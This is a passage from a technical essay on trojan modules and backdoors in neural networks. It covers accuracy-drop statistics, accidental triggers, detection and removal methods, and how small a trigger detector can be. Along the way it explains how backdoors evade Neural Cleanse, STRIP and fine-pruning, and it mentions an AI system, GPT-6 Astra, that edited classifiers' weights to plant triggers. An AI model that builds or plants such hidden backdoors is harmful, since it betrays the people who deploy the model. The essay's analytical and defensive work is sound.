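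A weighted sum can be enough to detect the trigger only because, by the last layer, the host model has condensed the preceding text into one vector for the current position. Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these vectors and found that a few examples were often enough for them to detect the trigger. The classifiers did better than chance even on text that stopped just before the trigger, probably because the surrounding task made the trigger predictable. A Lazarus neuron may therefore partly detect the kind of situation in which the trigger occurs. A detector working on raw text, without the host's earlier layers, would need many more weights.

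## What a measured accuracy drop of zero shows

A clean accuracy drop of zero can mean three different things:

- The host and the altered model make the same prediction on every possible input without the trigger.
- They make the same prediction on every image in a test set.
- Their accuracies on the test set are the same after rounding.

Each claim follows from the one above it, but not the other way round. Papers on trojan modules usually measure only the rounded accuracy.

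*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) makes a similar distinction for model theft, in which someone rebuilds a model by observing its outputs. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every input. Fidelity is the copy's agreement with the original on inputs from a chosen distribution, and task accuracy is its agreement with the true labels. TrojanNet is not functionally equivalent to its host even on ordinary images. The merge layer changes the probabilities, so at best the two make the same predictions.

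### When the merge layer cannot change a prediction

TrojanNet's merge layer keeps the host's prediction whenever the module outputs the same value for every class, including when every output is exactly zero. This holds for any image, and no test set is needed to show it.

The module's sigmoid outputs only come close to this condition. (A computer rounds a sigmoid to zero if the weighted sum is below roughly −100, but an output of 0.0001, the limit in the silence test, corresponds to a sum of only −9.2.)

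Outputs below that limit can change a prediction only if the host network's top two class probabilities differ by less than about 0.00023, as 0.4001 and 0.3999 do.

The number of predictions such a leak can change therefore depends on how many images have a margin this small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to language models whose weights have been slightly altered. If the margins of the 12,630 traffic-sign test images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about three images would have a margin this small. The number of changed predictions is probably lower, since a classifier that is right 97% of the time seldom gives its top two classes nearly equal scores, and the leak would also have to favour the second-placed class.

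LoneNeuron comes closer to guaranteeing unchanged clean accuracy. Its neuron outputs exactly zero unless all 32 bits match, and the write-back layer has no bias that could change the feature map when the neuron outputs zero.

### No changes in n images

A test set can show that changed predictions are rare, but not that they never happen. If a share π of all images would change, the probability that none of n independent test images does is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this probability is 5%:

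π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect.

| Test set | Images | Upper limit if no prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pubfig | 650 | 0.46% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 12,630 | 0.024% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 0.006% |
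| YouTube Face | 64,150 | 0.005% |

The image counts for Pubfig, GTSRB and YouTube Face come from the appendix of the TrojanNet paper. For GTSRB, the appendix and the dataset's Hugging Face page both give 12,630 traffic signs, so the 12,603 in the main text is probably a mistake. For YouTube Face, the main text describes ten test images for each of 1,283 people, which would make 12,830 images and an upper limit of 0.023%.

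The limits are valid only if the images are independent. The traffic-sign photographs are video frames, 30 for each physical sign, so the test set contains only 421 signs. If all frames of a sign always gave the same result, the limit would be 0.7% instead of 0.024%. The corner of the picture changes somewhat from frame to frame, so the right figure is between these two.

The formula also requires a count of changed predictions, which Tang and colleagues do not report. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Comparing accuracy is not a thorough way to look for changed predictions, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones and papers round the figure.

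### Rounding

The reported drop of 0.0 points on traffic signs is consistent with a net loss of up to six correct answers, or up to twelve if Tang and colleagues rounded both accuracies before subtracting. If six of the 12,630 predictions changed, the upper limit on the rate of changed predictions would rise from 0.024% to about 0.094%.

The silence test suggests that rounding mattered. If every patch that failed this test made the host lose a correct answer, the accuracy drops would be as follows.

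| Host | Patches that failed the silence test | Expected drop (points) | Reported drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| YouTube Face | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Pubfig | 0.12% | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The expected drop for YouTube Face is 0.049 before rounding, just under the 0.05 that would round to 0.1. All four reported drops are consistent with the module misfiring on every host and causing a loss large enough to appear in the results for only two. But four rounded numbers are weak evidence, especially since many of the failed patches may not have changed an answer.

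### Flips in opposite directions

Accuracy also stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly in compressed language models, such as those that store each weight with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call both kinds of change "flips". In their tests, accuracy usually changed by no more than two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

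Compression can change a model's right and wrong answers in ways that largely balance out in its accuracy. One explanation is that the margin between the model's first and second choices is smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the margin averaged 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. After compression to four bits, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the wrong answers became right, which made up for much of the accuracy lost when right answers changed.

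Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

Compression changes nearly every weight, so these numbers do not carry over to an appended trojan module, where gains and losses should rarely cancel. Suppose that a misfire assigns a traffic sign to one of the 43 classes at random. Of the affected images, nearly all of the 97% that the host classified correctly would become wrong, and one in 43 of the other 3% would become right. Losses would outnumber gains by more than a thousand to one, so the accuracy drop is a fairly good count of full misfires, apart from rounding. Only images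 whose top two classes were nearly tied would flip in both directions about equally often.

Cancellation matters much more if the attacker changes the host's own weights. In the edited version of Llama-3.2-1B, dozens of answers per test were different, but accuracy hardly changed. Replacing a subnet also changes the host, so the median drop of 0.24 points for VGG-16 may reflect more than 24 changed predictions out of 10,000.

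### Accidental triggers

An ordinary input can also contain the trigger by chance. The probability of this depends on how many patterns the detector accepts and how often such patterns occur in the inputs.

For LoneNeuron, Liu and colleagues calculate the probability without assuming anything about the images. If the attacker draws each of the 32 bits at random, each has a one-in-two chance of matching the image's bit, whatever that bit is, so the chance that all of them match is 2^−32, or about 2.3 in 10 billion. This is an average over all the patterns the attacker might have drawn. Once the pattern is fixed, images with identical bits either all match or all fail to match. For example, a module whose pattern matched a completely black image would misfire on every completely black image.

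Liu and colleagues also measured accidental matches with shorter patterns. With 8 bits, they found between 36.9 and 39.5 matches per 10,000 tests, depending on the dataset, against 39.1 in theory. With 16 bits, they found about 0.15 per 10,000, as expected. With 32 bits they found none, but this is weak evidence. They ran just over 400 million tests in total, and even if all of them had used 32 bits, the expected number of matches would have been about 0.1. The 32-bit figure therefore depends on the calculation, which agrees with the measurements for the shorter patterns.

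TrojanNet accepts a much larger share of the possible patterns. Its triggers make up 4,368 of the 65,536 black-and-white patterns in a 4 × 4 square, or 6.7%. The share is smaller for an attached module, which keeps only the triggers it needs.

| Host | Triggers kept | Share of random black-and-white patterns that are triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Any host, one trigger | 1 | 0.0015% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 0.07% |
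| Pubfig | 83 | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 2.0% |
| Complete module | 4,368 | 6.7% |

On random black-and-white squares, TrojanNet's complete module would fire almost 300 million times as often as LoneNeuron. It hardly ever fires on photographs because they rarely contain sixteen neighbouring pixels that are each either pure black or pure white. Unlike LoneNeuron's, TrojanNet's low false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of images the host receives.

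### Inputs unlike the test set

The 3/n limit applies only to images from the same source as the test set. A sharp screenshot or a scanned page could behave differently, because every TrojanNet trigger is five black pixels on white, and small black text on a white page produces such patterns. For example, a vertical line one pixel wide that crosses the square, with one more black pixel beside it, is a trigger. The pattern would still have to be in the right place, and resizing the image would usually turn some of the pixels grey.

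A test set of traffic signs contains no pages of text. ImageNet has classes for web sites, menus and crossword puzzles, but they make up only a small part of the validation set. Tang and colleagues took the patches for their silence test from the task datasets, so it does not cover such images either.

The handwritten-digit classifier that GPT-6 Astra edited lost no accuracy, but it was tested only on images whose lower right corner is nearly always black. A scanned digit with a bright edge in that corner would probably set off the trigger detector, and someone using the classifier on real scans might come across one quite soon.

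### The same answers with different confidence

The probabilities may change even if every prediction stays the same. The printed merge formula, softmax(7g + 3f), where g is the module's outputs and f is the host's probabilities, changes them greatly when the host has many classes. The following figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

Suppose that a host with 1,000 classes is completely certain of its answer, and that the module is silent. The exponent is 3 for the predicted class and 0 for the other 999, so the highest probability is

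e^3 / (e^3 + 999) = 20.1 / 1,019.1 ≈ 2.0%

No clean image can get a higher confidence than this. If the image carries a trigger for another class, the exponent for that class is 7, and its probability is

e^7 / (e^7 + e^3 + 998) ≈ 52%

Even with accuracy unchanged, a system that asks a person to check every image with a confidence below 50% would send every clean image to that person and act on the triggered ones without a check.

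Tang and colleagues added the temperature and the softmax to raise the 30% limit of a plain weighted sum. Their formula raises the limit only to 32% for the 43 traffic-sign classes, and it lowers the limit to 2% for 1,000 classes.

The results would differ for the released code, which according to TrojanZoo adds the two outputs without weights, and for TrojanZoo's own version, which doubles the module's output.

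| Version | Exponent for each class | Highest confidence on a clean image | Confidence on a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the paper | 7g + 3f | 2.0% | 52% |
| TrojanZoo | 14g + 3f | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| Plain addition with the same temperature and softmax | 10g + 10f | 95.7% | 49%, tied with the host's class |

The figures are for 1,000 classes and a host that is completely certain of its prediction. With plain addition, the combined model would keep most of its confidence on a clean image, but the trigger could at most raise the target class to the same score as the host's predicted class. Since the reported attack success rate is 100%, the released code may also scale up the module's output. The 2% therefore follows from the published formula, and the model that Tang and colleagues tested may not have shown it.

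### Comparing predictions directly

A researcher who has both the original host and the altered one can count the images on which they disagree. Dutta and colleagues propose two such measures for compressed models. One is the share of flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It is as easy to compute as accuracy, but it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their figures by 20% to 40%. A test for trojans should include these changes, because the trigger detector can also misfire on images that the host already got wrong.

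The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. Among compressed models, the two measures were almost perfectly correlated on MMLU (rank correlation 0.98). They would not match under TrojanNet's printed formula. If the module is silent and the host network gives all its probability to one of 1,000 classes, no prediction flips, but the divergence is ln(50.7), or about 3.9, on every image.

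Singh recommends that anyone who calls two models equivalent should state the largest acceptable difference in advance, and should report the changed answers along with the difference in accuracy. He audited 16 published claims about compressed models, and none stated such a limit. Work on trojans has the same gap. Cao and colleagues, for example, call their losses negligible without saying how large a loss would be acceptable.

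The margin determines how many test images a study needs. Singh's formula for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence, if the true difference is zero, is

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly, and m is the margin. If a replaced subnet changes 1% of images in this way, it takes about 2,500 images to confirm that the accuracies are within 0.5 points of each other. Confirming that they are within 0.1 points takes about 62,000, more than the ImageNet validation set contains.

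For a module with a separate detector, counting how often the detector fires is even more informative, because activations cannot cancel each other out. Cao and colleagues counted one activation in 185,260 tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate, averaged over their hosts and datasets, is about 0.0026%.

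## What other inspections find

Besides measuring a downloaded model's clean accuracy, a customer can search for a trigger, examine single neurons, compare the model with a trusted copy, screen inputs while the model runs, or look for traces in the weights. Trojan modules pass some of these inspections and fail others.

### Rebuilding the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, searches for a trigger without knowing whether there is one. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of all other classes to that class. An ordinary model needs a fairly large patch for every class. In a model with a trojan, a small patch is enough for the attacker's class, because the trigger is such a patch.

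The anomaly index measures how much a class differs from the rest. It is the distance between the class's patch size and the median size, divided by the median of all these distances. Suppose the ten classes of a model need patches of 5, 36, 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 46, 48 and 50 pixels. The median size is 42 and the median distance is 4, so the class with the smallest patch has an index of 37 / 4, or about 9. An index above 2 is the usual sign of a trojan.

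Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign classifiers. Its anomaly index was above 2 for BadNets and TrojanAttack but below 2 for TrojanNet, close to the value for a clean model. They got the same result with NeuronInspect, which compares heat maps of the pixels that matter most for each class.

TrojanNet had a trigger for every class in this test, so no class would have stood out even if the search had found all the triggers. But the search did not find them, since the patch it produced for a class with a trigger was as large as one for a clean class.

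Pang and colleagues provide independent evidence for the case of a single target class. They call the attack ESB, for "Embarrassingly-Simple-Backdoor", and cite the TrojanNet paper for it. The table shows the anomaly index of the attacker's class and the size of the rebuilt trigger. The real trigger had 9 pixels.

| Inspection | BadNets: index | TrojanNet: index | BadNets: rebuilt size | TrojanNet: rebuilt size |
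|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| TABOR (a variant of Neural Cleanse) | 3.26 | 0.89 | 5.6 | 43.4 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.01 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.71 | none | none |

The attacker's class had an index of 0.04, which put it almost exactly in the middle of the ten classes. The patches that Neural Cleanse and TABOR rebuilt did not overlap with the real trigger. The last two rows are weak evidence about TrojanNet in particular, because DeepInspect and NeuronInspect flagged none of the eight attacks in this comparison.

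### Why the search finds nothing to follow

Neural Cleanse changes the patch in small steps, each along the gradient, the direction that most raises the score of the class it is testing. A module that is inactive on ordinary images contributes almost nothing to this gradient.

For TrojanNet, the effect can be estimated from the slope of a sigmoid, which is its output multiplied by one minus its output and so is at most 0.25. At an output of 0.0001, the slope is also about 0.0001, or 1/2,500 of that maximum. The search therefore follows the host network's gradient and never gets near the trigger. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the training on ordinary image patches, which they added partly for this purpose.

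LoneNeuron's neuron outputs exactly zero on ordinary images, so its slope is zero too. Liu and colleagues tested LoneNeuron with Neural Cleanse and got an anomaly index of 1.585.

Replacing a subnet has the same effect. In a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 that Qi and colleagues had altered, the rebuilt trigger had a size of more than 40, about 4% of the image's 1,024 pixels, and resembled a bird, the attacker's target class. In a VGG-16 poisoned with the same trigger, the rebuilt one had a size below 5, about 0.5% of the image, and matched the real trigger. The large patches worked about as well on the model before the attack, so the search had found a weakness of the unaltered model, and an inspector would have had no reason to suspect the altered one.

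### Examining single neurons

Tang and colleagues also tried inspecting individual neurons instead of the model's output. Their method starts from a blank image and changes pixels to make one neuron respond as strongly as possible, with a penalty for each pixel used. A small pattern should be enough if the neuron belongs to a trojan. For one TrojanNet neuron, the pattern appeared at exactly the position of the trigger.

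They call this result preliminary. They already knew which neuron to examine, whereas an inspector would have to test thousands or millions. The number of ordinary neurons that also respond to small patterns matters just as much, since each would be a false alarm.

The method has an advantage with TrojanNet because the mask keeps the pattern from appearing anywhere else. An inspector who can open the model can read the position from the mask instead of searching for it.

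ABS, another detection method, stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for any that raise the score of a single class. Liu and colleagues write that ABS detects TrojanNet, whereas Pang and colleagues report no ABS result for it and describe most methods of this type as ineffective or inapplicable. The difference may come from whether the inspection includes the added neurons or only the original network. ABS missed LoneNeuron even when Liu and colleagues pointed the method at the right neuron, which never became active.

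### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

Every appended module changes the host's structure, so comparing the host with the original architecture exposes the module. A TrojanNet is far too small to noticeably affect speed or file size, but a published architecture has a fixed number of parameters, so a count that is off by even one is suspicious. Pang and colleagues mention this kind of check as a drawback of attacks that change the architecture.

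The count does not help against a replaced subnet or edited weights, which leave the structure unchanged, but a file integrity check does. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, and the customer recomputes it after the download. If a single weight has changed, the fingerprints differ. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a check easily detects an overwritten file, but write that practitioners seldom take it seriously.

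Both comparisons have limits. A fingerprint covers the stored file, not weights that someone changes after the program has loaded them. It is also useless if the publisher is the attacker, or if a firm paid someone else to train the model and no other copy exists. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a fine-tuned model never matches the fingerprint of the model it started from. With HAMLOCK, the comparison could reveal the rewritten neuron but not the payload, which is in the chip.

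### Screening inputs while the model runs

An inspector can also check the inputs for triggers instead of examining the model. STRIP, for example, blends each input with many other images and records how much the model's predictions vary. The predictions will differ widely when an ordinary photograph of a stop sign is blended with 100 other pictures, but if the photograph carries a trigger that survives blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class.

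Another method, NEO, covers one part of the image at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes. The table shows how many triggered inputs each method caught.

| Method | Attack | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Subnet replacement | 89.25% | 10% | Qi and colleagues |
| STRIP | Poisoned data | 81.70% | 10% | Qi and colleagues |
| STRIP | TrojanNet | 10% | 5% | Pang and colleagues |
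| STRIP | BadNets | 7% | 5% | Pang and colleagues |
| NEO | TrojanNet | 64% | 5% | Pang and colleagues |
| NEO | BadNets | 29% | 5% | Pang and colleagues |

STRIP caught most triggers for a replaced subnet, but it also stopped one ordinary image in ten. It caught far fewer triggers when they were blended images, photo filters or printed patches.

On poisoned models, STRIP caught 82% of triggers in one study and 7% in the other. The stricter limit on false alarms explains at most part of this difference. The triggers and training methods also differed, so neither figure is a general detection rate.

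STRIP's low detection rate for TrojanNet follows from the attack's design. Blending changes the sixteen pixel values, so the module no longer recognises its pattern and STRIP cannot distinguish the image from a clean one. LoneNeuron's trigger is even more easily disrupted, and STRIP did no better than guessing against it. NEO covers the patch, which removes TrojanNet's trigger completely and switches the prediction back. It caught more triggers for TrojanNet than for any of the seven other attacks.

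A defender who already has examples of the trigger can do much better. Liu and colleagues trained a small image classifier to separate triggered images from ordinary ones, and it was 98.6% accurate for BadNets and TrojanNet. But against LoneNeuron, with 10,000 triggered and 10,000 ordinary images, neither this classifier nor three others exceeded 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

People can often see TrojanNet's trigger too. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 213 students compared pairs of images and judged 67.3% of the TrojanNet images to be different from the original, compared with 4.5% of the LoneNeuron images and 4.3% of identical pairs. The students saw the original next to the altered image, but someone monitoring a real system would not have the original.

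### Disabling a module without finding it

Some treatments of the input or the model make a trigger fail even if no one has detected it. Pang and colleagues measured how much each treatment lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Treatment | Fall for BadNets | Fall for TrojanNet | Clean accuracy lost (TrojanNet host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise and averaging the answers | 0.5 | 89.1 | 0.3 |
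| Shrinking and enlarging the image | 2.2 | 89.9 | 4.0 |
| Passing the image through a network that redraws it | 6.0 | 87.8 | 11.2 |
| Removing rarely used neurons, then retraining | 82.9 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Retraining on deliberately disturbed images | 83.2 | 100.0 | 10.9 |

All five treatments disabled TrojanNet. The three that alter the input cut its success rate from 100% to about 10–12%, roughly what a trigger with no effect would score with ten classes. Random noise did this while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, though it did almost nothing against BadNets. Pang and colleagues attribute TrojanNet's weakness to its added structure as well as its fixed trigger. A customer can apply these treatments without knowing that a module is there, so they are the most practical protection against this attack.

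Fine-pruning, the fourth treatment, works much better on a poisoned model than on one with a replaced subnet. Qi and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10. They removed up to 95% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, starting with those that respond least to clean images, and then retrained the model for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Attack success fell from 100% to 0% in the poisoned model. In the model with the replaced subnet, it rose from 97.75% to 99.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.40% to 70.46%.

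Fine-pruning assumes that the trojan's neurons are inactive on clean images. Qi and colleagues explain that only the last neuron of their path has to be inactive, so the path's channel in the convolutional layer can be as active as any other. At least 26 of the layer's 512 channels remained after pruning, and the path's channel was evidently among them.

Liu and colleagues tested LoneNeuron against a method that removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, and the result depended on the host network. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the method eliminated the trojan by the time clean accuracy had fallen from 92.6% to 89.3%. In the smaller classifiers for digits and traffic signs, the trigger still worked every time when clean accuracy was down to 20%. Februus, which cuts out and repaints the image regions that most influence a prediction, reduced attack success from 100% to 88.84%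 on traffic signs and 77.68% on CIFAR-10. It did not locate the trigger, and destroyed it only when a repainted region happened to overlap it.

### Traces in the weights

Two detection methods from 2026 examine a model's weights without running it. One of them, DFBScanner, presented by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examines only the final layer. For a trigger to work, the attacker's class must score higher than all others, and training often achieves this by raising some of that class's weights or its bias. DFBScanner combines several measures of such irregularities into one score.

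The detection method caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 models with backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

Even this false alarm rate matters when a website checks every upload. If 100 of 100,000 models contained a backdoor, the scanner would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 950 clean models, so roughly nine in ten warnings would be wrong.

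The method relies on changes to the final layer, but TrojanNet leaves the host's weights unchanged, so a scan of that layer would find nothing new. The same applies to LoneNeuron, which acts near the input.

Subnet replacement should leave a more obvious trace, because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which ordinary training rarely does. A program could count these zeros in seconds, but models pruned to save space would also contain many.

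For language models, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this raw value is almost useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produce very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a few clean fine-tunes. In one model, this comparison ranked "ledger", part of the real trigger "Quartz ledger:", first among 49,152 tokens.

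The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but the method recovered no triggers from two kinds of attacker who had prepared for it. The models had well under a billion parameters, and other work on weight analysis suggests that detection may be harder in larger ones. Khilar cites a test for poisoned add-on weights whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned data, so it is unclear whether the method would find weights that someone edited directly, as GPT-6 Astra did in the news classifier.

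Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can make changes, some of them sparse, that no efficient test of the parameters can detect.

### How many users would look

Most of these inspections help only if someone does them. Liu and colleagues asked 199 machine-learning researchers, 91 practitioners, 75 students and 35 security researchers what they usually do with a model from the internet or a third party. The percentages are based on the 376 respondents who had used such a model, and respondents could choose several answers.

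| Usual step | Researchers | Practitioners | Students | Security researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure its accuracy | 73.7% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 67.7% |
| Read the code | 44.6% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tune it | 66.1% | 51.7% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| Run a scanning tool | 9.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Use it without any check | 22.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 35.5% |

Accuracy was the most common check in every group, but trojan modules are designed to pass it. Fewer than one in ten respondents in any group used a scanning tool. Reading the code could reveal an appended module, but not a replaced subnet, which changes only numbers in a file.

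The figures are rough. Volunteers described their own habits and may have claimed to be more careful than they are. Only 31 security researchers had used third-party models, so their 54.8% could easily be 40% or 70% in a larger sample. At least one of them must have ticked both "without any check" and "measure its accuracy", since the two answers add up to 32. The survey dates from 2022 at the latest, before downloading large language models became common.

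People reading the code can also miss a trojan module. Liu and colleagues showed LoneNeuron's seven lines of code to seven industry practitioners, and none saw an obvious problem. A reviewer of the paper, however, noticed the unexplained numbers that fix the 32 positions. GitHub's security scanner passed all the altered models.

Outsiders had many opportunities to make such changes. On one sharing site, 19 of the 50 most popular computer-vision models were versions by people with no connection to the original authors. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the popular sites checked uploads for backdoors or tampering at the time.

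There is much less evidence from deployed systems. Qi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran their attacks only in the laboratory. Microsoft has said that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but Lazarus is only one method. The detection rates in this section all come from models that researchers altered, so they cannot show how common trojan modules are in models that people download.

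## How small a trigger detector can be

A TrojanNet with a single output uses 361 parameters to detect one trigger. A single handwritten neuron with 17 parameters can detect the same trigger.

### One neuron for one pattern

A TrojanNet trigger is a 4 × 4 square with 11 white pixels (1) and five black ones (0). Give a neuron a weight of +1 for each position where the trigger is white and −1 for each position where it is black, and set its bias to −10. With ReLU, the output for a patch x is

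s(x) = max(0, Σ w_i x_i − 10)

The weighted sum is 11 if the patch matches the trigger. Each wrong pixel lowers it by 1, either by removing a white pixel with weight +1 or by adding one with weight −1. The neuron therefore outputs max(0, 1 − d) for a patch with d wrong pixels, which is 1 for the trigger and 0 for the other 65,535 black-and-white patterns. The neuron has 16 weights and a bias.

Suppose that the trigger's four rows are 1101, 1011, 0111 and 1100.

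| Patch | White pixels with weight +1 | White pixels with weight −1 | Sum with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One white pixel turned black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One black pixel turned white | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A TrojanNet trigger with one black pixel elsewhere | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| All white | 11 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| All black | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Photographs also contain grey pixels, with values between 0 and 1. For these, d is the sum of the differences between the patch and the trigger. The neuron fires only if d is below 1, so the patch can differ from the trigger by an average of just under 16 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. If all sixteen values were random and independent, a patch would come that close about once in 21 trillion tries (16 factorial), but the pixels of real photographs are not independent.

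The neuron could replace TrojanNet's detector without changing the merge layer. The neuron's output on ordinary images would be exactly zero, unlike TrojanNet's.

A detector that only had to tell one TrojanNet trigger from the others would need six parameters. Every trigger has exactly five black pixels, so if the five expected positions are black, the rest must be white. A neuron with a weight of −1 on those five positions and a bias of +1 fires on its own trigger and on none of the other 4,367. But it also fires on every completely black corner. The other eleven weights only keep the neuron from firing on patches that are not triggers.

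### Break-even at 44 triggers

Detecting n triggers with separate neurons takes 17n parameters. TrojanNet needs 352 + 9n, because its triggers share every layer except the last. The two counts are equal at n = 44.

| Triggers | Separate neurons | TrojanNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 361 |
| 43 (traffic signs) | 731 | 739 |
| 44 | 748 | 748 |
| 83 (Pubfig faces) | 1,411 | 1,099 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 17,000 | 9,352 |
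| 4,368 (all) | 74,256 | 39,664 |

To detect one trigger, TrojanNet is 21 times as large as it needs to be. It uses its size efficiently only if an attacker wants dozens of triggers or more. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that much of its size serves to keep it from activating on ordinary patches.

Silence is expensive even when there are many triggers. Suppose that a neuron with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768 turns the sixteen pixels into a single number N, as if they were the digits of a binary number. A second neuron squares N. If M is the number that belongs to a trigger, a third neuron can compute

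max(0, 1 − (N − M)²) = max(0, 2MN − N² + 1 − M²)

The result is 1 for that trigger and 0 for every other black-and-white pattern. Each trigger adds two weights and a bias, so all 4,368 triggers need about 13,100 parameters, a third of TrojanNet's count. On grey patches, however, N can take any value from 0 to 65,535, and a neuron fires whenever N is within 1 of its M. If values of N were spread evenly, up to 13% of grey patches would set off one of the 4,368 triggers. TrojanNet responded to at most 0.15% of random patches in Tang and colleagues' silence test.

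### Two lower bounds

A detector that fires on exactly one pattern must depend on every pixel of it. If the detector ignored a pixel, it would also fire on the pattern with that pixel changed. A detector that ignores k pixels fires on at least 2^k patterns.

The argument assumes that every pattern can occur. The six-parameter neuron needs only five pixels because it only has to handle patterns with exactly five black pixels. Similarly, the corner of handwritten digit images is nearly always black, which is one reason an edit of six weights could be enough for Wang and colleagues.

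The other bound concerns how much information it takes to specify a trigger. Take a family of detectors, meaning one design with different settings, and a set of K possible triggers. For every trigger in the set, some setting should fire on it, and no setting should fire on more than a fraction ε of the set. With b bits there are 2^b settings. Each covers at most εK triggers, and together they must cover all K, so 2^b × εK ≥ K, which gives

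b ≥ log₂(1/ε)

A detector that fires on exactly one of K triggers has ε = 1/K. A family of such detectors needs 13 bits for TrojanNet's 4,368 triggers (log₂ 4,368 ≈ 12.1, rounded up), 16 bits for all black-and-white patterns in a 4 × 4 square, and 32 bits for LoneNeuron's patterns. If each detector may fire on 1% of the set, the family needs only 7 bits.

The 17-parameter neuron meets this bound exactly. Its weights are all +1 or −1, so each holds one bit, and the bias follows from the number of positive weights. The same 17 parameters take up 544 bits when stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

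### Why neither bound is a parameter count

A network can apply the same weight to many pixels. The first filter in VGG-16 has 27 weights and a bias, but it slides over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so together its outputs depend on every pixel.

One weight can also store many bits. If the program computes N with fixed multiplications, it only needs to store M, a 16-bit number, for a single trigger, so the detector has one parameter. However, the calculation can lose precision, because M² can exceed four billion and ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million.

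A trigger detector can be written entirely in code, with no weights. Liu and colleagues discuss a simple attack that adds up all pixel values, divides by a number D and fires if the remainder equals a chosen value. If the remainders are evenly spread, it fires on one in D ordinary images, and choosing one of D remainders takes log₂ D bits, which is again the lower bound. They rejected the design because a large D may force the attacker to change the image considerably, while a small D causes many false positives.

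The detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* has no trained weights either. Its trigger is a 3 × 3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. An extra connection leads from the input image to a pooling layer (a layer that summarises small regions) deep in the network. On the way, fixed functions compute two numbers for each pixel, whose value x runs from −1 for black to 1 for white:

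(e^(βx) − δ)^α and (e^(−βx) − δ)^α

The detector averages each expression over a 3 × 3 window and multiplies the two averages. With the constants given for a simpler version of the detector (β = 1, δ = 1, α = 10), the left expression is 224 for a white pixel, 0 for mid-grey and 0.01 for black. The right expression has the same values with white and black swapped. A window of five white and four black pixels gives about 12,400, while an all-white window gives about 2. The result goes to the later layers, where it overwhelms the normal signal.

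Averaging discards the arrangement of the pixels, so by the same arithmetic a plain edge with six white pixels on one side and three black ones on the other gives about 11,200, nearly as much as the checkerboard. The detector therefore responds to strong black-and-white contrast in a small area, and small print would probably set it off.

A backdoored VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 had 10.0% accuracy with the trigger, the level of random guessing. Its clean accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.4% for a model without the backdoor. Each figure comes from the best of 50 training runs, chosen by how much the trigger lowered accuracy, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

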